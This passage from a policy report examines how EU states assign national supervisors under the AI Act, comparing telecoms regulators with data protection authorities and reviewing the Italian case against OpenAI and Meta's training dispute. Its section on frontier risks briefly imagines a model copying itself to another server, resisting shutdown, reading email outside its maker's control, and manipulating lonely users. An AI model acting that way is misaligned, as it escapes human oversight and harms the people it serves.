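In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board, on which the national data protection authorities sit, recommended that member states choose those authorities as market surveillance authorities for high-risk systems and as contact points. Nine of the 14 states Pinto covers gave them some market surveillance work, but only Luxembourg made its authority the contact point. The Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and Poland left them out. The German data protection authorities called their exclusion a "massive weakening of fundamental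 rights". They quoted the draft law's reasoning that data protection authorities concentrate mainly on fundamental rights and that leaving them out would remove supposed barriers to innovation. The German government apparently wanted a supervisor that would also consider innovation.

Hungary and, for now, Ireland went further and kept the lead role inside a ministry. This is quick because it requires no new institution. But the Act requires national authorities to work independently and impartially, which may be hard for a minister who is also responsible for promoting the country's businesses.

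### What the new duties changed in national law

After naming an authority, a member state must also give it powers in national law and fit them in with existing rules. *The Decentralisation of EU Digital Regulation*, by Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello, compares how all 27 states did this for four EU laws: the DSA; the AI Act; the Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of the largest platforms; and the Platform-to-Business Regulation, which protects firms that sell through platforms. It lists the national measures up to March 2026, counts the national laws that each EU law had affected, and records which powers and tasks the new measures spelled out.

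Every member state had at least five affected laws. The Czech Republic, France and Germany had the most, and the DSA alone affected more than 30 German legal instruments. The researchers attribute the high counts to the dense rules these countries already had on digital services, which left more to adjust. The number of affected laws therefore doesn't indicate whether supervision is good or bad.

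The DSA affected many more national laws than the Digital Markets Act. Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello say this is partly because the Commission alone enforces the Digital Markets Act, so member states have less to arrange. That is plausible, but the DSA also covers far more services, and comparing these two laws cannot separate the two causes. By March 2026 the AI Act had changed national law relatively little, which the researchers attribute to its recent adoption.

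The second finding is more relevant to frontier models. National legislators wrote the most detailed rules on fines and other sanctions and paid less attention to cooperation and support. For frontier models, the rules on cooperation and support matter most, because under the AI Act national authorities can mostly only help the AI Office.

Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello conclude that enforcement drifts back to the national level whatever design the EU chooses. The evidence supports this for the DSA and for AI systems, where national bodies do much of the work, but it is weaker for laws that the Commission enforces alone. Six states had neither passed nor proposed legislation for the Digital Markets Act, but this did not give national authorities control of cases under that law. The AI Act's rules on models are closer to the Digital Markets Act's arrangement than to the DSA's.

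### Missed deadlines

The Commission reacted quickly when states were late under the DSA. States had to name their coordinators by 17 February 2024, according to the news agency Agence Europe. The Commission sent letters of formal notice, the first step in an infringement case, to 13 states. The letters went to Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Poland, Portugal and Slovakia on 24 April, to Belgium, Croatia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden in July, and to Bulgaria in December.

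Only four of the 13 had failed to name a coordinator. The other nine had named one but not given it the powers it needed, such as the power to impose penalties. Estonia and Slovakia soon complied. In December 2024 the Commission sent reasoned opinions, the second step of the infringement procedure, to Belgium, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. On 7 May 2025 it referred the Czech Republic, Cyprus, Poland, Portugal and Spain to the Court of Justice.

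Compliance with the AI Act was worse. States had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. Pinto found that a week before the deadline, 21 of the 27 had not put an implementing law before parliament and 13 had not announced their authorities. Only Denmark and Lithuania completed the legal designation in time. Pinto attributes the delays to disputes over powers, slow legislatures and national politics, such as Germany's early election. Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) complained in *Frist zur Benennung von KI-Aufsicht abgelaufen* (2025) that companies and public bodies now lacked a binding contact for questions about the Act. In a letter published by the digital rights group epicenter.works, 31 organisations asked the Commission to act.

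Germany's law came almost a year late. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), the Bundestag adopted it on 11 June 2026 and the Bundesrat approved it on 10 July. Poland's lower house passed its bill on the same day as the Bundestag, but the upper house still had to approve it. Greece expected to publish a draft that month.

The Commission's list of contact points had seven entries in September 2025, according to Euronews, and eight in March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Italy was the only addition. The list was still out of date in April 2026, when the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* had no entry for Denmark, Finland, Hungary or Malta, although all four had designated authorities. It also marked Slovenia's choice as pending, months after the Slovenian law took effect.

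According to the same page, the Commission may open infringement cases against states that missed the deadline. As of March 2026 it had opened none, according to Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello, and none was publicly known by early December, 16 months after the AI Act deadline. Under the DSA, the Commission sent the first letters within ten weeks of the deadline and made the first court referrals within 15 months.

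The European Commission instead proposed the 2026 amending regulation, citing delays in naming national authorities as one reason the Act was hard to apply. The regulation postponed the high-risk rules. Suing states for having no supervisor while asking them to agree to delay much of the supervision would have been awkward. That excuse is weaker now, because national authorities have been responsible for enforcing the Act's bans and some of its transparency rules since August 2026.

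Member states were also late to appoint authorities under the Data Governance Act, an earlier EU law on data sharing. Agence Europe reported that 18 states received letters of formal notice for not appointing the required authority.

### Denmark's missing supervisor

Sources appear to conflict on whether Denmark has chosen its authorities. Its Law No. 467, in force since 2 August 2025, made the Agency for Digital Government the coordinating market surveillance authority and contact point, and also gave market surveillance powers to the data protection authority and the court administration. Yet B.T.'s newspaper report *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (6 August 2026) states that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor. The digital ministry confirmed that it was still working on this.

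The two accounts probably concern different parts of the AI Act. The 2025 law seems to cover the rules that already applied when Denmark passed it, chiefly the bans on certain practices. The newspaper was writing about the transparency rules that had taken effect four days earlier, such as the duty to label deepfakes. The previous government's bill to set up the wider supervision lapsed with the March 2026 election, and the ministry planned to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council told the newspaper that in the meantime a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

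A "settled" state can still have gaps, and the six states with no authority at all have larger ones. They have no contact point through which to send the AI Office a formal request, though their governments can still raise concerns on the AI Board, where ministries or state offices represented Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece in September 2024. The gap does not affect the AI Office's own work on frontier models and their makers' chatbots. But if a company in Zagreb or Tallinn builds a chatbot on someone else's model and hides from customers that they are talking to a machine, no national authority is responsible for stopping it under the AI Act.

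## What does a telecommunications regulator bring?

A telecoms regulator has engineers, lawyers and long experience of supervising large companies that know their own business better than it does. It has rarely had to judge harm to fundamental rights, and it has never dealt with products that might help someone build a weapon. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) is a useful test case because it is one of the largest telecoms regulators in the EU. If it can add little to the supervision of frontier models, smaller ones probably can't add much either.

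### From telephones to AI

The agency started in 1998 as the regulator for telecoms and post, when Germany opened its telephone market to competition. It took on electricity and gas networks in 2005 and railways in 2006, and now has about 3,000 staff. Much of their work concerns what a network owner may charge competitors for using its lines, who may transmit on which radio frequency, and where new power lines should run.

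Some of the agency's work is related to AI. It checks radio equipment on sale, and in 2017 it banned Cayla, a talking doll that sent children's speech over a poorly secured wireless connection. It treated the doll as a hidden listening device and told parents to destroy it. It also sets IT security requirements for the companies that run Germany's electricity and gas networks. It therefore knows about hacking threats to the power grid, but not about the AI models that hackers might use.

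The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's telecommunications regulator, has been the country's Digital Services Coordinator since May 2024. A separate unit with its own head does that work, and the law protects the unit from instructions.

### What the German law gives it

Germany's implementing law, the KI-MIG, took effect on 29 July 2026. In a press release that day, the Bundesnetzagentur described itself as "an enabler and point of contact for the whole AI ecosystem". Its president, Klaus Müller, promised security, protection of basic rights and support for innovation.

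The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) makes the agency the market surveillance authority unless the law names another body, and there are many such exceptions. The table shows who supervises some typical systems when the AI Office does not have exclusive power over them.

| AI system | Supervisor in Germany |
|---|---|
| A company's recruitment tool | Bundesnetzagentur |
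| A bank's credit-scoring tool | BaFin, the financial regulator |
| The same bank's recruitment tool | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Software in a medical device | The existing product-safety authority |
| Facial recognition used by the federal police | Independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur |
| Facial recognition used by a state's police | An authority chosen by that state |
| AI that a broadcaster uses for journalism | An authority under state law |
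| AI that a federal tax office uses to administer taxes | Bundesnetzagentur, with the finance ministry's consent |

The last row is odd because the agency needs the finance ministry's agreement to use its enforcement powers against a federal tax office that it suspects of breaking the AI Act. If the ministry does not agree within a deadline that the agency sets, the ministry takes over the case.

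The agency has only a small part in notification. The authorities that already handle notification under product-safety law do that work, and the federal cybersecurity office, BSI, temporarily does it for biometric systems. BSI also tells market surveillance authorities about suspected security flaws in high-risk systems.

The law also sets up a coordination and competence centre at the agency. Other authorities can ask the centre for expert help, and it tries to get them to interpret the Act consistently. The centre cannot give orders to the 16 federal states (the *Länder*), because the German constitution largely forbids the federation and the states from running an administration jointly. The agency also receives complaints from the public and forwards those that other authorities should handle.

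Finally, the agency advises companies. It runs an AI Service Desk, which includes an online tool for estimating a system's risk level. It must also operate at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies develop and test AI systems with guidance from officials. The government's bill, published by the Bundestag, assumes that the sandbox will offer legal guidance but no computing power or data.

### Habits from opening the telephone market

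Telecoms regulators write rules in advance, whereas competition authorities mostly act after a company has done something wrong. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur first defines a market, such as wholesale access to the lines that run into people's homes, and asks whether one company dominates it. If so, the agency can order that company to let competitors use its network, and can control the price. It publishes a draft decision, companies comment, and the European Commission can object. The dominant company, usually Deutsche Telekom, often sues, so officials write their decisions expecting a court to review them.

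This experience suits general-purpose models in some ways. Like telecoms operators, their makers are few, rich and much better informed than their supervisor, and the AI Act, like telecoms law, imposes duties before anything has gone wrong. An authority used to demanding cost data from Deutsche Telekom is unlikely to accept an AI company's first answer. Telecoms regulators also know technical standards, which will matter a great deal for high-risk systems.

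Telecoms regulation moves at a pace less suited to AI. EU law allows up to five years between reviews of the same telecoms market, while AI developers release new models every few months. Mistakes also do less harm in telecoms. A regulator that sets an access price too high can lower it later, but it cannot take back help that a model has given to someone making a weapon.

The agency's legal position is also weaker in AI than in telecoms. A company that appeals against a telecoms decision must normally comply in the meantime. The KI-MIG gives the same immediate effect to BaFin's decisions and to certain product-safety decisions, but does not mention the agency's general decisions on AI. Under ordinary German administrative law, an appeal would therefore seem to suspend an order to withdraw a product, unless the agency gave specific reasons for enforcing the order immediately.

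The agency's early work under the DSA was mostly preparation. In August 2024 it approved an organisation that settles disputes between users and platforms out of court. In October it named its first "trusted flagger", an organisation whose reports of illegal content must be given priority by platforms. In January 2025, before the federal election, it held a stress test in which large platforms worked through scenarios such as disinformation campaigns. It was not known to have fined anyone under the DSA in its first year.

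The agency's choice of trusted flagger drew public accusations of censorship, partly because its announcement had promised the quick removal of hate and fake news, much of which is legal. The agency then reworded the announcement to specify illegal content. The error was small, but a regulator with more experience of free-speech disputes would probably have avoided it.

The DSA record is weak evidence of how the agency would treat a powerful AI company. Most of the largest platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland, and the Commission supervises them directly, so the agency had few large companies to act against. It has fined firms for unlawful advertising calls for years, but the maximum for each offence is €300,000, far below the maximum fines in the AI Act.

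### One door for firms

The German government wanted companies to deal with as few authorities as possible. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, called the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur as the central body pragmatic. DIHK (2026), the association of German chambers of commerce, complained that the rules on supervision were partly opaque.

"One door" can mean a single authority for all AI or a single authority for each company to deal with. The Bundesrat, the chamber of parliament that represents the states, wanted the first, with the agency also supervising AI in products such as machinery. The government replied in the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026) that a company should keep the authority it already knows. It argued that nobody can judge the risk of an AI component separately from the machine or toy that contains it.

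That argument is good for medical devices but less convincing for banks, since a bank must go to BaFin about its credit tool and to the Bundesnetzagentur about its recruitment tool. The Bundesrat warned that the boundary between the two authorities would cause uncertainty. The government expected few borderline cases and reasonably argued that financial supervisors know little about hiring.

For frontier models, the number of places to complain matters mainly because it affects whether authorities notice a shared fault. If the same fault in a model affects a bank's credit tool, a hospital's device and a state's school software, three authorities could each receive one complaint and treat it as a local problem. As the central complaints office and single point of contact, the agency is the body most likely to notice the connection and tell the AI Office.

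### The dispute with the data protection authorities

Under Article 74(8) of the AI Act, the supervisor of high-risk AI in policing, border control, the courts and elections must be either a data protection authority or another body designated under the same conditions, which include complete independence. The German government could have chosen the data protection authorities, but it created a new chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur.

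The chamber consists of the agency's president and its two vice-presidents. They decide by majority, take no instructions and report to the Bundestag every year. The government modelled the chamber on the agency's ruling chambers, the court-like panels that decide telecoms and energy cases.

The state data protection authorities attacked the plan as soon as the draft appeared. In *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025) they accepted that they need not supervise all AI, but insisted that EU law had already given them this part. The DSK, the joint conference of the federal and state authorities, set out the legal case in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). It had three main objections:

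- Article 74(8) allows another body only where a member state had already given that body the supervision of police data.
- Data protection authorities would still have to examine the same police systems under data protection law, so companies and police forces would face two supervisors.
- A federal agency may not supervise how the states' own police and schools use AI, because the constitution leaves those fields to the states.

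In the bill, the government argued that splitting the work would cause disputes over who is responsible, and that authorities might interpret the Act differently. It objected to the data protection authorities because they focus on fundamental rights and have no experience regulating products. It also said that AI specialists are scarce and that several authorities would have to compete for them.

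Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the federal data protection commissioner, called the remark about product experience a problematic generalisation. She pointed out in her office's *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026) that the AI Act takes the independence of data protection authorities as its benchmark for the most sensitive uses. She asked for data protection authorities to write binding guidelines for market surveillance authorities and to be consulted in difficult cases, but did not demand the supervisory role for her own office.

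The data protection authorities won the argument over the states' own use of AI, which the final law leaves to authorities the states choose. They lost the argument over the chamber. The law only requires market surveillance authorities to involve them where their responsibilities are affected, and it doesn't provide for binding guidelines.

Whether the chamber satisfies EU law is still uncertain. The DSK's narrow reading is hard to reconcile with the words "any other authority" in Article 74(8), so the government was probably free to choose a new body. The chamber's independence is more doubtful. The directive on police data, which sets the conditions, requires a supervisor to have its own budget, but the chamber uses the agency's staff and money. A submission from Hamburg on the 2025 draft raised a similar objection. The three people who run the chamber also run the agency, which answers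 to federal ministries for much of its other work, and the Left Party's members of the digital committee doubted that this met the Act's requirements. When the Bundesrat asked the government to check the point again, the government replied, without giving further reasons, that it had already done so and that the chamber met the conditions.

In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Germany had broken EU energy law, partly because government ordinances had dictated how the Bundesnetzagentur should calculate network charges. The German government is the largest shareholder in Deutsche Telekom, the main company that the agency regulates. A legal guarantee of independence is therefore not enough to show that the agency is independent in practice. Neither fact shows that ministers interfere in particular cases, though, and the agency has often ruled against Deutsche Telekom.

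### Would AI be a neglected goal?

Eric Biber, an American law professor, argued in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) that agencies with several goals tend to neglect some of them. An agency has limited staff, money and attention, and politicians reward the results they can see. When two goals compete, officials put their effort into the one that is easier to measure or closer to the agency's main mission. A forest service, for example, can count the timber it sells more easily than the wildlife it protects. This can happen without bad faith, even if the law gives both goals equal weight.

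The theory predicts neglect only where goals compete. If the same work serves both goals, a broad mandate does no harm. For example, one inspector and one laboratory may be enough to check a connected toy for both radio faults and illegal AI functions. Biber's examples came mostly from American agencies that manage land and natural resources, so the argument gives reason for suspicion but is not evidence about German regulators.

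That suspicion has some basis here. AI accounts for 43 planned posts in an agency of about 3,000, and the government also plans to give the agency work under two EU laws on data sharing. Most of the political attention the agency receives concerns energy, where everyone can see prices and the progress of new power lines.

The more serious competition is probably within the AI work, between helping companies and policing them. An agency can count the questions it has answered and the start-ups it has admitted to a sandbox more easily than the harm it has prevented. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the digital committee's report on the bill, includes a resolution that calls on the agency to develop performance figures for its advice, but not for its enforcement. Biber's theory would predict that the better staff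 will work on advice.

The Greens proposed that the agency systematically analyse complaints for patterns and possible systemic risks. The committee rejected their motion, but it contained 20 other demands, so the vote does not show that anyone opposed this idea. It would still have been the most useful task for supervising frontier models, because a fault in a model may first appear as scattered complaints about different products. Without such analysis, noticing a pattern depends on the initiative of individual officials.

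Other parts of the law help guard against neglect. The chamber's annual report gives the Bundestag a basis for questions, and the coordination centre has staff who work only on AI. The government must also evaluate the arrangement within 18 months, by late January 2028. But the high-risk rules start only on 2 December 2027, so the first evaluation will cover less than two months of their enforcement. A second evaluation is due within three years of the law's entry into force.

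One standard remedy for this problem is to give a neglected goal to a separate body. The Greens wanted something like this for the chamber, with an independent unit similar to the one that handles the DSA. Another remedy is to give an outside authority a formal say, as the federal commissioner proposed with her binding guidelines. The German legislature adopted neither. Neither would help much with weapons and loss of control, because the KI-MIG covers only AI systems and gives the agency no task concerning the models themselves.

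### A smaller regulator: Lithuania

Lithuania's Communications Regulatory Authority (RRT) has a similar background and the same two lead roles, but far fewer staff. It regulates telecoms, post and the railway market, and has long run a hotline for illegal online content. Slovenia's AKOS is similar but also supervises broadcasting.

Lithuania met the AI Act's deadline and Germany did not, perhaps because Lithuania is a small country with one obvious candidate for regulator and so had less to argue about. Lithuania also has no federal states that must supervise their own police. It made its Innovation Agency, which helps companies develop new products, the notifying authority, so the regulator does not have to do all the work.

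The disadvantage is limited specialist knowledge. The German government says in its bill that even the Bundesnetzagentur will need outside experts, because its staff often have broad knowledge but do not specialise in particular fields of AI. RRT will presumably need them more, and has less money to pay them.

The two regulators have the same limited powers over frontier models, so they would differ mainly in the requests they send to the AI Office. The Bundesnetzagentur will probably receive more complaints and write better-documented requests. RRT may send them faster because its staff have fewer colleagues to consult.

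## What does a data protection authority bring?

A data protection authority enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Unlike a telecoms regulator, it already has direct powers over the companies that train general-purpose models, because they train on text about real people and store what their users type. In 2023 an order from Italy's authority led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for four weeks, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. But a data protection authority can act only on problems with personal data, and most of the dangers of frontier models are unrelated to personal data.

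### The case for giving them the job

In a statement on 16 July 2024, the European Data Protection Board argued that its members already had experience with AI that processes personal data, according to *EDPB Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The Board asked member states to make its members the market surveillance authorities for high-risk AI in four areas: law enforcement, migration and border control, courts and elections, and biometric systems used for any of those purposes. For other high-risk uses that affect personal data, it asked governments only to consider appointing them.

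In those four areas, Article 74(8) of the AI Act already requires the supervisor to be either a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions. Germany chose the second option. Such a body takes no instructions, has its own staff and budget, and has members who are appointed transparently and serve for at least four years. The Board was therefore asking governments to rule out the second option.

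The Board was more modest about the models themselves, noting that a national authority may have jurisdiction over a general-purpose model that involves personal data and asking for a proper role for its members whenever such questions arise. In November 2024 it answered a letter from the AI Office about the statement. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EDPB response on the role of data protection authorities*, the Board stressed collaboration with the Office, particularly over high-risk systems.

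Independence matters most when the government itself uses the AI. A minister cannot tell a data protection authority not to investigate the police's use of facial recognition. Independence could also help when a government is trying to persuade an AI company to build a data centre and does not want the company investigated.

Data protection authorities have also handled cases about algorithms for years. The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they seriously affect a person, and gives people a right to human review. In 2021 Italy's authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million over software that rated its riders. The same year, the Dutch authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using the nationality of childcare benefit applicants, including to look for fraud. Such cases give officials experience in investigating why software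 treated a person as it did, which is close to what the high-risk rules will require, but not in investigating what a hostile user could do with a system.

### Luxembourg's bill

Luxembourg is the only member state to have proposed its data protection authority, the CNPD, as sole lead under the AI Act. The government filed bill 8476 on 23 December 2024, according to Arendt's *New Luxembourg bill designates national authorities under the AI act*. CNPD's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the government chose to extend existing mandates to avoid overlap and use existing expertise. The CNPD would be the default market surveillance authority and the single point of contact, and would run a regulatory sandbox. It would also assess certain high-risk systems before the police and the migration authorities use them. The AI Act provides for this double role, but the CNPD would later supervise systems it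 had approved.

The Conseil d'État (2026), which reviews Luxembourg's bills before parliament votes, raised several formal objections on 10 July 2026. The most relevant is that, when different authorities receive complaints about the same AI system, the bill does not settle which authority should lead, how they should coordinate their investigations, or how to avoid conflicting penalties. A fault in a frontier model could easily cause this, because it would appear in a bank's product and a hospital's at about the same time.

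A formal objection usually means that parliament must amend the bill or vote on it a second time, at least three months after the first vote. The bill also assigns tasks to a medicines agency that did not yet exist, and the Conseil d'État will not waive the second vote until the law creating that agency is in force. On 1 September 2026 the CNPD was still "expected soon" to take on its new tasks, according to Chronicle.lu's *Government Appoints New President & Commissioner of CNPD* (2026). By early December, the bill was not publicly known to have been adopted.

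The CNPD has about 85 staff, and its ordinary work is growing. Tageblatt's *Zahl der Beschwerden bei Datenschutzkommission stark angestiegen* (2026) reports that complaints rose from 516 in 2024 to 846 in 2025. About three-quarters concerned people's rights to see or delete their data, or whether a company could lawfully use the data at all. MLex's *Luxembourg privacy watchdog highlights AI, data sharing in 2025 annual report* (2026) reports that the CNPD issued seven fines in 2025, totalling €216,061. It can also act against very large companies, and in 2021 it fined Amazon €746 million over targeted advertising. A Luxembourg court annulled that fine in March 2026 because the CNPD had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, though the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law.

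An authority with these habits would probably handle AI one complaint at a time. That works well for someone whom a recruitment tool has unfairly rejected, but it is a poor way to find dangers that have not yet harmed anyone.

### The Dutch pair

The Dutch government published its draft implementing act on 20 April 2026, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Decentralised supervision and coordinated enforcement*. Under the draft, most of the ten market surveillance authorities would oversee companies they already supervise. The law firm De Clercq cites the two financial supervisors, the food and product safety authority and the labour inspectorate as examples.

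Conventus Law says the data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate share the roles of coordinator and contact point, but the Future of Life Institute's tracker lists only the inspectorate as contact point. The AI Act calls for a single contact point, so the inspectorate would probably send the formal requests to the AI Office.

The arrangement partly answers the German government's objection that data protection authorities have no experience of regulating products. The inspectorate has that experience, and the data protection authority knows about fundamental rights. The drawback is that companies and other regulators have to deal with two coordinators. Members of the D66 party asked how ten authorities would share knowledge and apply the rules uniformly, in questions published on 1848, a Dutch site for parliamentary documents. In June the financial markets regulator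 AFM (2026) supported much of the bill but objected to how it split powers between the AFM and the central bank.

No later stage of the Dutch bill was publicly known by December 2026, so the pair had not yet coordinated anything under it.

### Italy against OpenAI

Data protection authorities have a longer record against model makers under the GDPR. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it had no establishment in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), so each national authority could act for its own residents. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order that temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. According to PPC Land (2026), its reasons were the breach, doubts about the legal basis for using the data,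 poor information for users and the lack of age verification. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

On 11 April the Garante set its conditions for lifting the ban:

- OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data.
- People had to be able to object to the use of their data for training, even if they had never used ChatGPT.
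- OpenAI could no longer justify training by its contract with users. It had to rely on consent or on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that allows some uses of personal data without consent.
- It had to ask users their age at once, and introduce proper age verification later.
- It had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the order with producing a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks. These measures benefited users but did not change what the model could do.

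The Garante continued investigating and formally notified OpenAI of its accusations in January 2024. On 2 November 2024 it adopted a decision, announced in December, to fine OpenAI €15 million and order a six-month public awareness campaign. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, the main finding was that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. The law firm ADVANT Nctm reports that the Garante also found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach, verify ages or run the earlier campaign.

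OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. In March 2025 a Rome court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the decision. The court examined only the first ground, whether the Garante still had the power to decide. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the breach, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised it as the company's European establishment. Under the lead-authority rule, the case then belonged to the Irish authority.

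The Garante argued that the rule did not cover violations that had ended before OpenAI had an establishment in Europe. The court relied instead on a 2019 European Data Protection Board opinion that a pending case moves with the company until an authority adopts a final decision. The court added that the Garante's approach would force judges to examine the merits of a case just to find out who could investigate it. Other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Dublin.

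The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Garante said in March 2026 that it had to see the court's reasons before considering an appeal, and the court published them on 28 May. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the annulled fine was the only final decision by any European authority about ChatGPT's launch period. The emergency order had changed the product within four weeks, but after three years the attempt to punish the company had produced no lasting penalty.

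### Meta's training data and the Board's opinion

The dispute over Meta went differently because the company already had its European headquarters in Ireland. In 2024 Meta planned to train its models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. In June the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause, and then asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI models and personal data. The Board adopted *Opinion 28/2024* that December.

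If a finished model contains no personal data, the GDPR governs its training but not the model itself. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that language models store no personal data, because their weights are numbers derived from fragments of words, not records about people.

The Board refused to give one answer for all models. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if two things are very unlikely, taking into account every means that someone might reasonably use:

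- that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model;
- that a user could obtain such data by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or by accident.

If a model gives out a private person's home address because a web page in its training data contained it, the maker will struggle to claim that the model is anonymous. The data protection authority judges each case on the maker's documentation, including tests of how well the model resists attempts to extract training data or find out whose data it learned from. These tests resemble the adversarial testing that the AI Act requires for models with systemic risk. An authority that can judge them therefore has some of the skills needed to examine a frontier model, although it uses those skills to look for leaked data rather than dangerous abilities.

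The Board also accepted that legitimate interest can justify training without consent if the company passes a three-step test. The company must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, it must need the data to pursue it, and people's interests must not outweigh it. The last step includes checking whether people could have expected their data to be used this way. If a company trained a model unlawfully and milder measures are not enough, an authority can order it to delete the model itself. In law, this is the strongest power any national regulator has over a general-purpose model, but no authority is publicly known to have used it against one.

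Meta resumed training in May 2025. It had improved its notices, made it easier to object, and begun removing identifying details from the data and filtering the models' output. The privacy group noyb argued that Meta needed people's prior consent, partly because it is hard to remove someone's data from a trained model. A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. The court refused in urgent proceedings on 23 May, finding that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. Hamburg's commissioner had begun a procedure to impose a three-month ban on using German users' data, but dropped it within days.

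Meta's safeguards improved, but the company kept the central part of its plan, which was to train on public posts unless people objected. Cross-Border Data Forum is therefore too generous in calling the outcome a success for the Irish authority on the grounds that Meta's final conditions bore little resemblance to its first proposal. The safeguards the article lists all concern the people in the data, not what the resulting models can do.

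In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to clarify that legitimate interest can cover AI training. This proposal is separate from the 2026 amending regulation and was still going through the legislature on 3 December 2026, according to Pliauškaitė's *Notes from the IAPP Europe*. If it passes, data protection authorities will find it harder to delay a model by questioning the legal basis of its training.

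### Four frontier risks

The GDPR requires companies to assess high risks to people's "rights and freedoms", but only risks that arise from processing personal data, so the requirement does not cover every danger from AI.

A model does not need personal data to find and exploit flaws in software, so the GDPR gives an authority no way to limit a model's ability in cyber offence. In a cyberattack, the GDPR applies mainly to the victims, who must protect the personal data they hold and normally report a breach within 72 hours. Luxembourg's authority recorded 425 breaches in 2025, a quarter of them from cyberattacks. If officials asked how each attack worked, they might learn that attackers were using a particular model, and could tell the AI Office. According to answers to Dutch parliamentary questions (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the Dutch authority has also warned of serious security risks in AI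 agents such as OpenClaw. A warning can help people decide whether to install an agent, but it does not bind the company whose model the agent uses.

**Help with weapons** is furthest from a data protection authority's mandate, because instructions for making a nerve agent are not information about a person. The GDPR may even complicate one safeguard, since a model maker that scans conversations for signs of weapon-building is processing personal data, some of it sensitive, and may have to justify this to the authority. It probably could, because preventing mass murder is a strong reason. But the authority's staff are trained to limit surveillance and have little basis for judging whether the scanning catches enough.

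In the same answers, the Dutch government treated far-reaching autonomy and the ability to interact with other hardware and software as possible sources of systemic risk, which the AI Act requires model providers to identify and reduce. These abilities make **loss of control** possible. The GDPR's right to human review helps a person whose loan a computer has refused, but it doesn't help against a model that copies itself to another server or resists being switched off. If an agent out of its maker's control read people's email, a data protection authority could investigate the intrusion, but it could not make the company test whether the model would do something similar in a setting without personal data.

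A data protection authority's mandate fits manipulation best. A chatbot that adapts its persuasion to a lonely user's fears relies on what that user has told it, which is personal data and often sensitive. In February 2023 Italy's Garante blocked the companion chatbot Replika, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people, and in 2025 it fined the maker €5 million. In July 2026 it fined the company behind Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, €158,000. According to *AI*, a news agency report by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, the authority opened the case on its own initiative and found poor privacy information, a late impact assessment and weak protection of minors. Even here, the findings concern the safeguards around the conversation, not what the chatbot said to keep people talking. A model that writes propaganda for millions of readers without using any data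 about them falls outside the mandate.

### A fast stop on the wrong ground

Supporters of a larger role for these authorities can reply that their powers work quickly, whatever their original purpose, and that in an emergency the legal ground may seem less important than the result. The Garante needed ten days to act against ChatGPT, while a national authority that formally asks the AI Office to act against a model maker's chatbot may wait four months to learn whether it will. Data protection authorities have also succeeded in other cases. Italy has kept the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek off its market, and the Irish authority went to court and got X to stop training Grok on Europeans' posts.

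The legal ground for a ban still matters, because it determines what the company must do to return to the market. OpenAI returned to Italy after adding a privacy notice, an opt-out and an age check. A model that could help someone make a pathogen could meet the same conditions without losing that ability. In the meantime, the ban would not protect anyone from a user in another country, or from someone who had already downloaded the model's weights.

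A ban that cited data protection but really aimed at weapons would also risk annulment, because a public authority must use its powers for the purpose the law gave them. The courts in Rome and Luxembourg have shown they are willing to strike down a data protection authority's decision without finding the company innocent.

Delaying a model's release is also a poor substitute for testing its safety. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports research that found the rules slow the release of language models in general. They can delay a harmless translation model as easily as a dangerous one, and they don't stop the release of a dangerous model whose developer complies with them.

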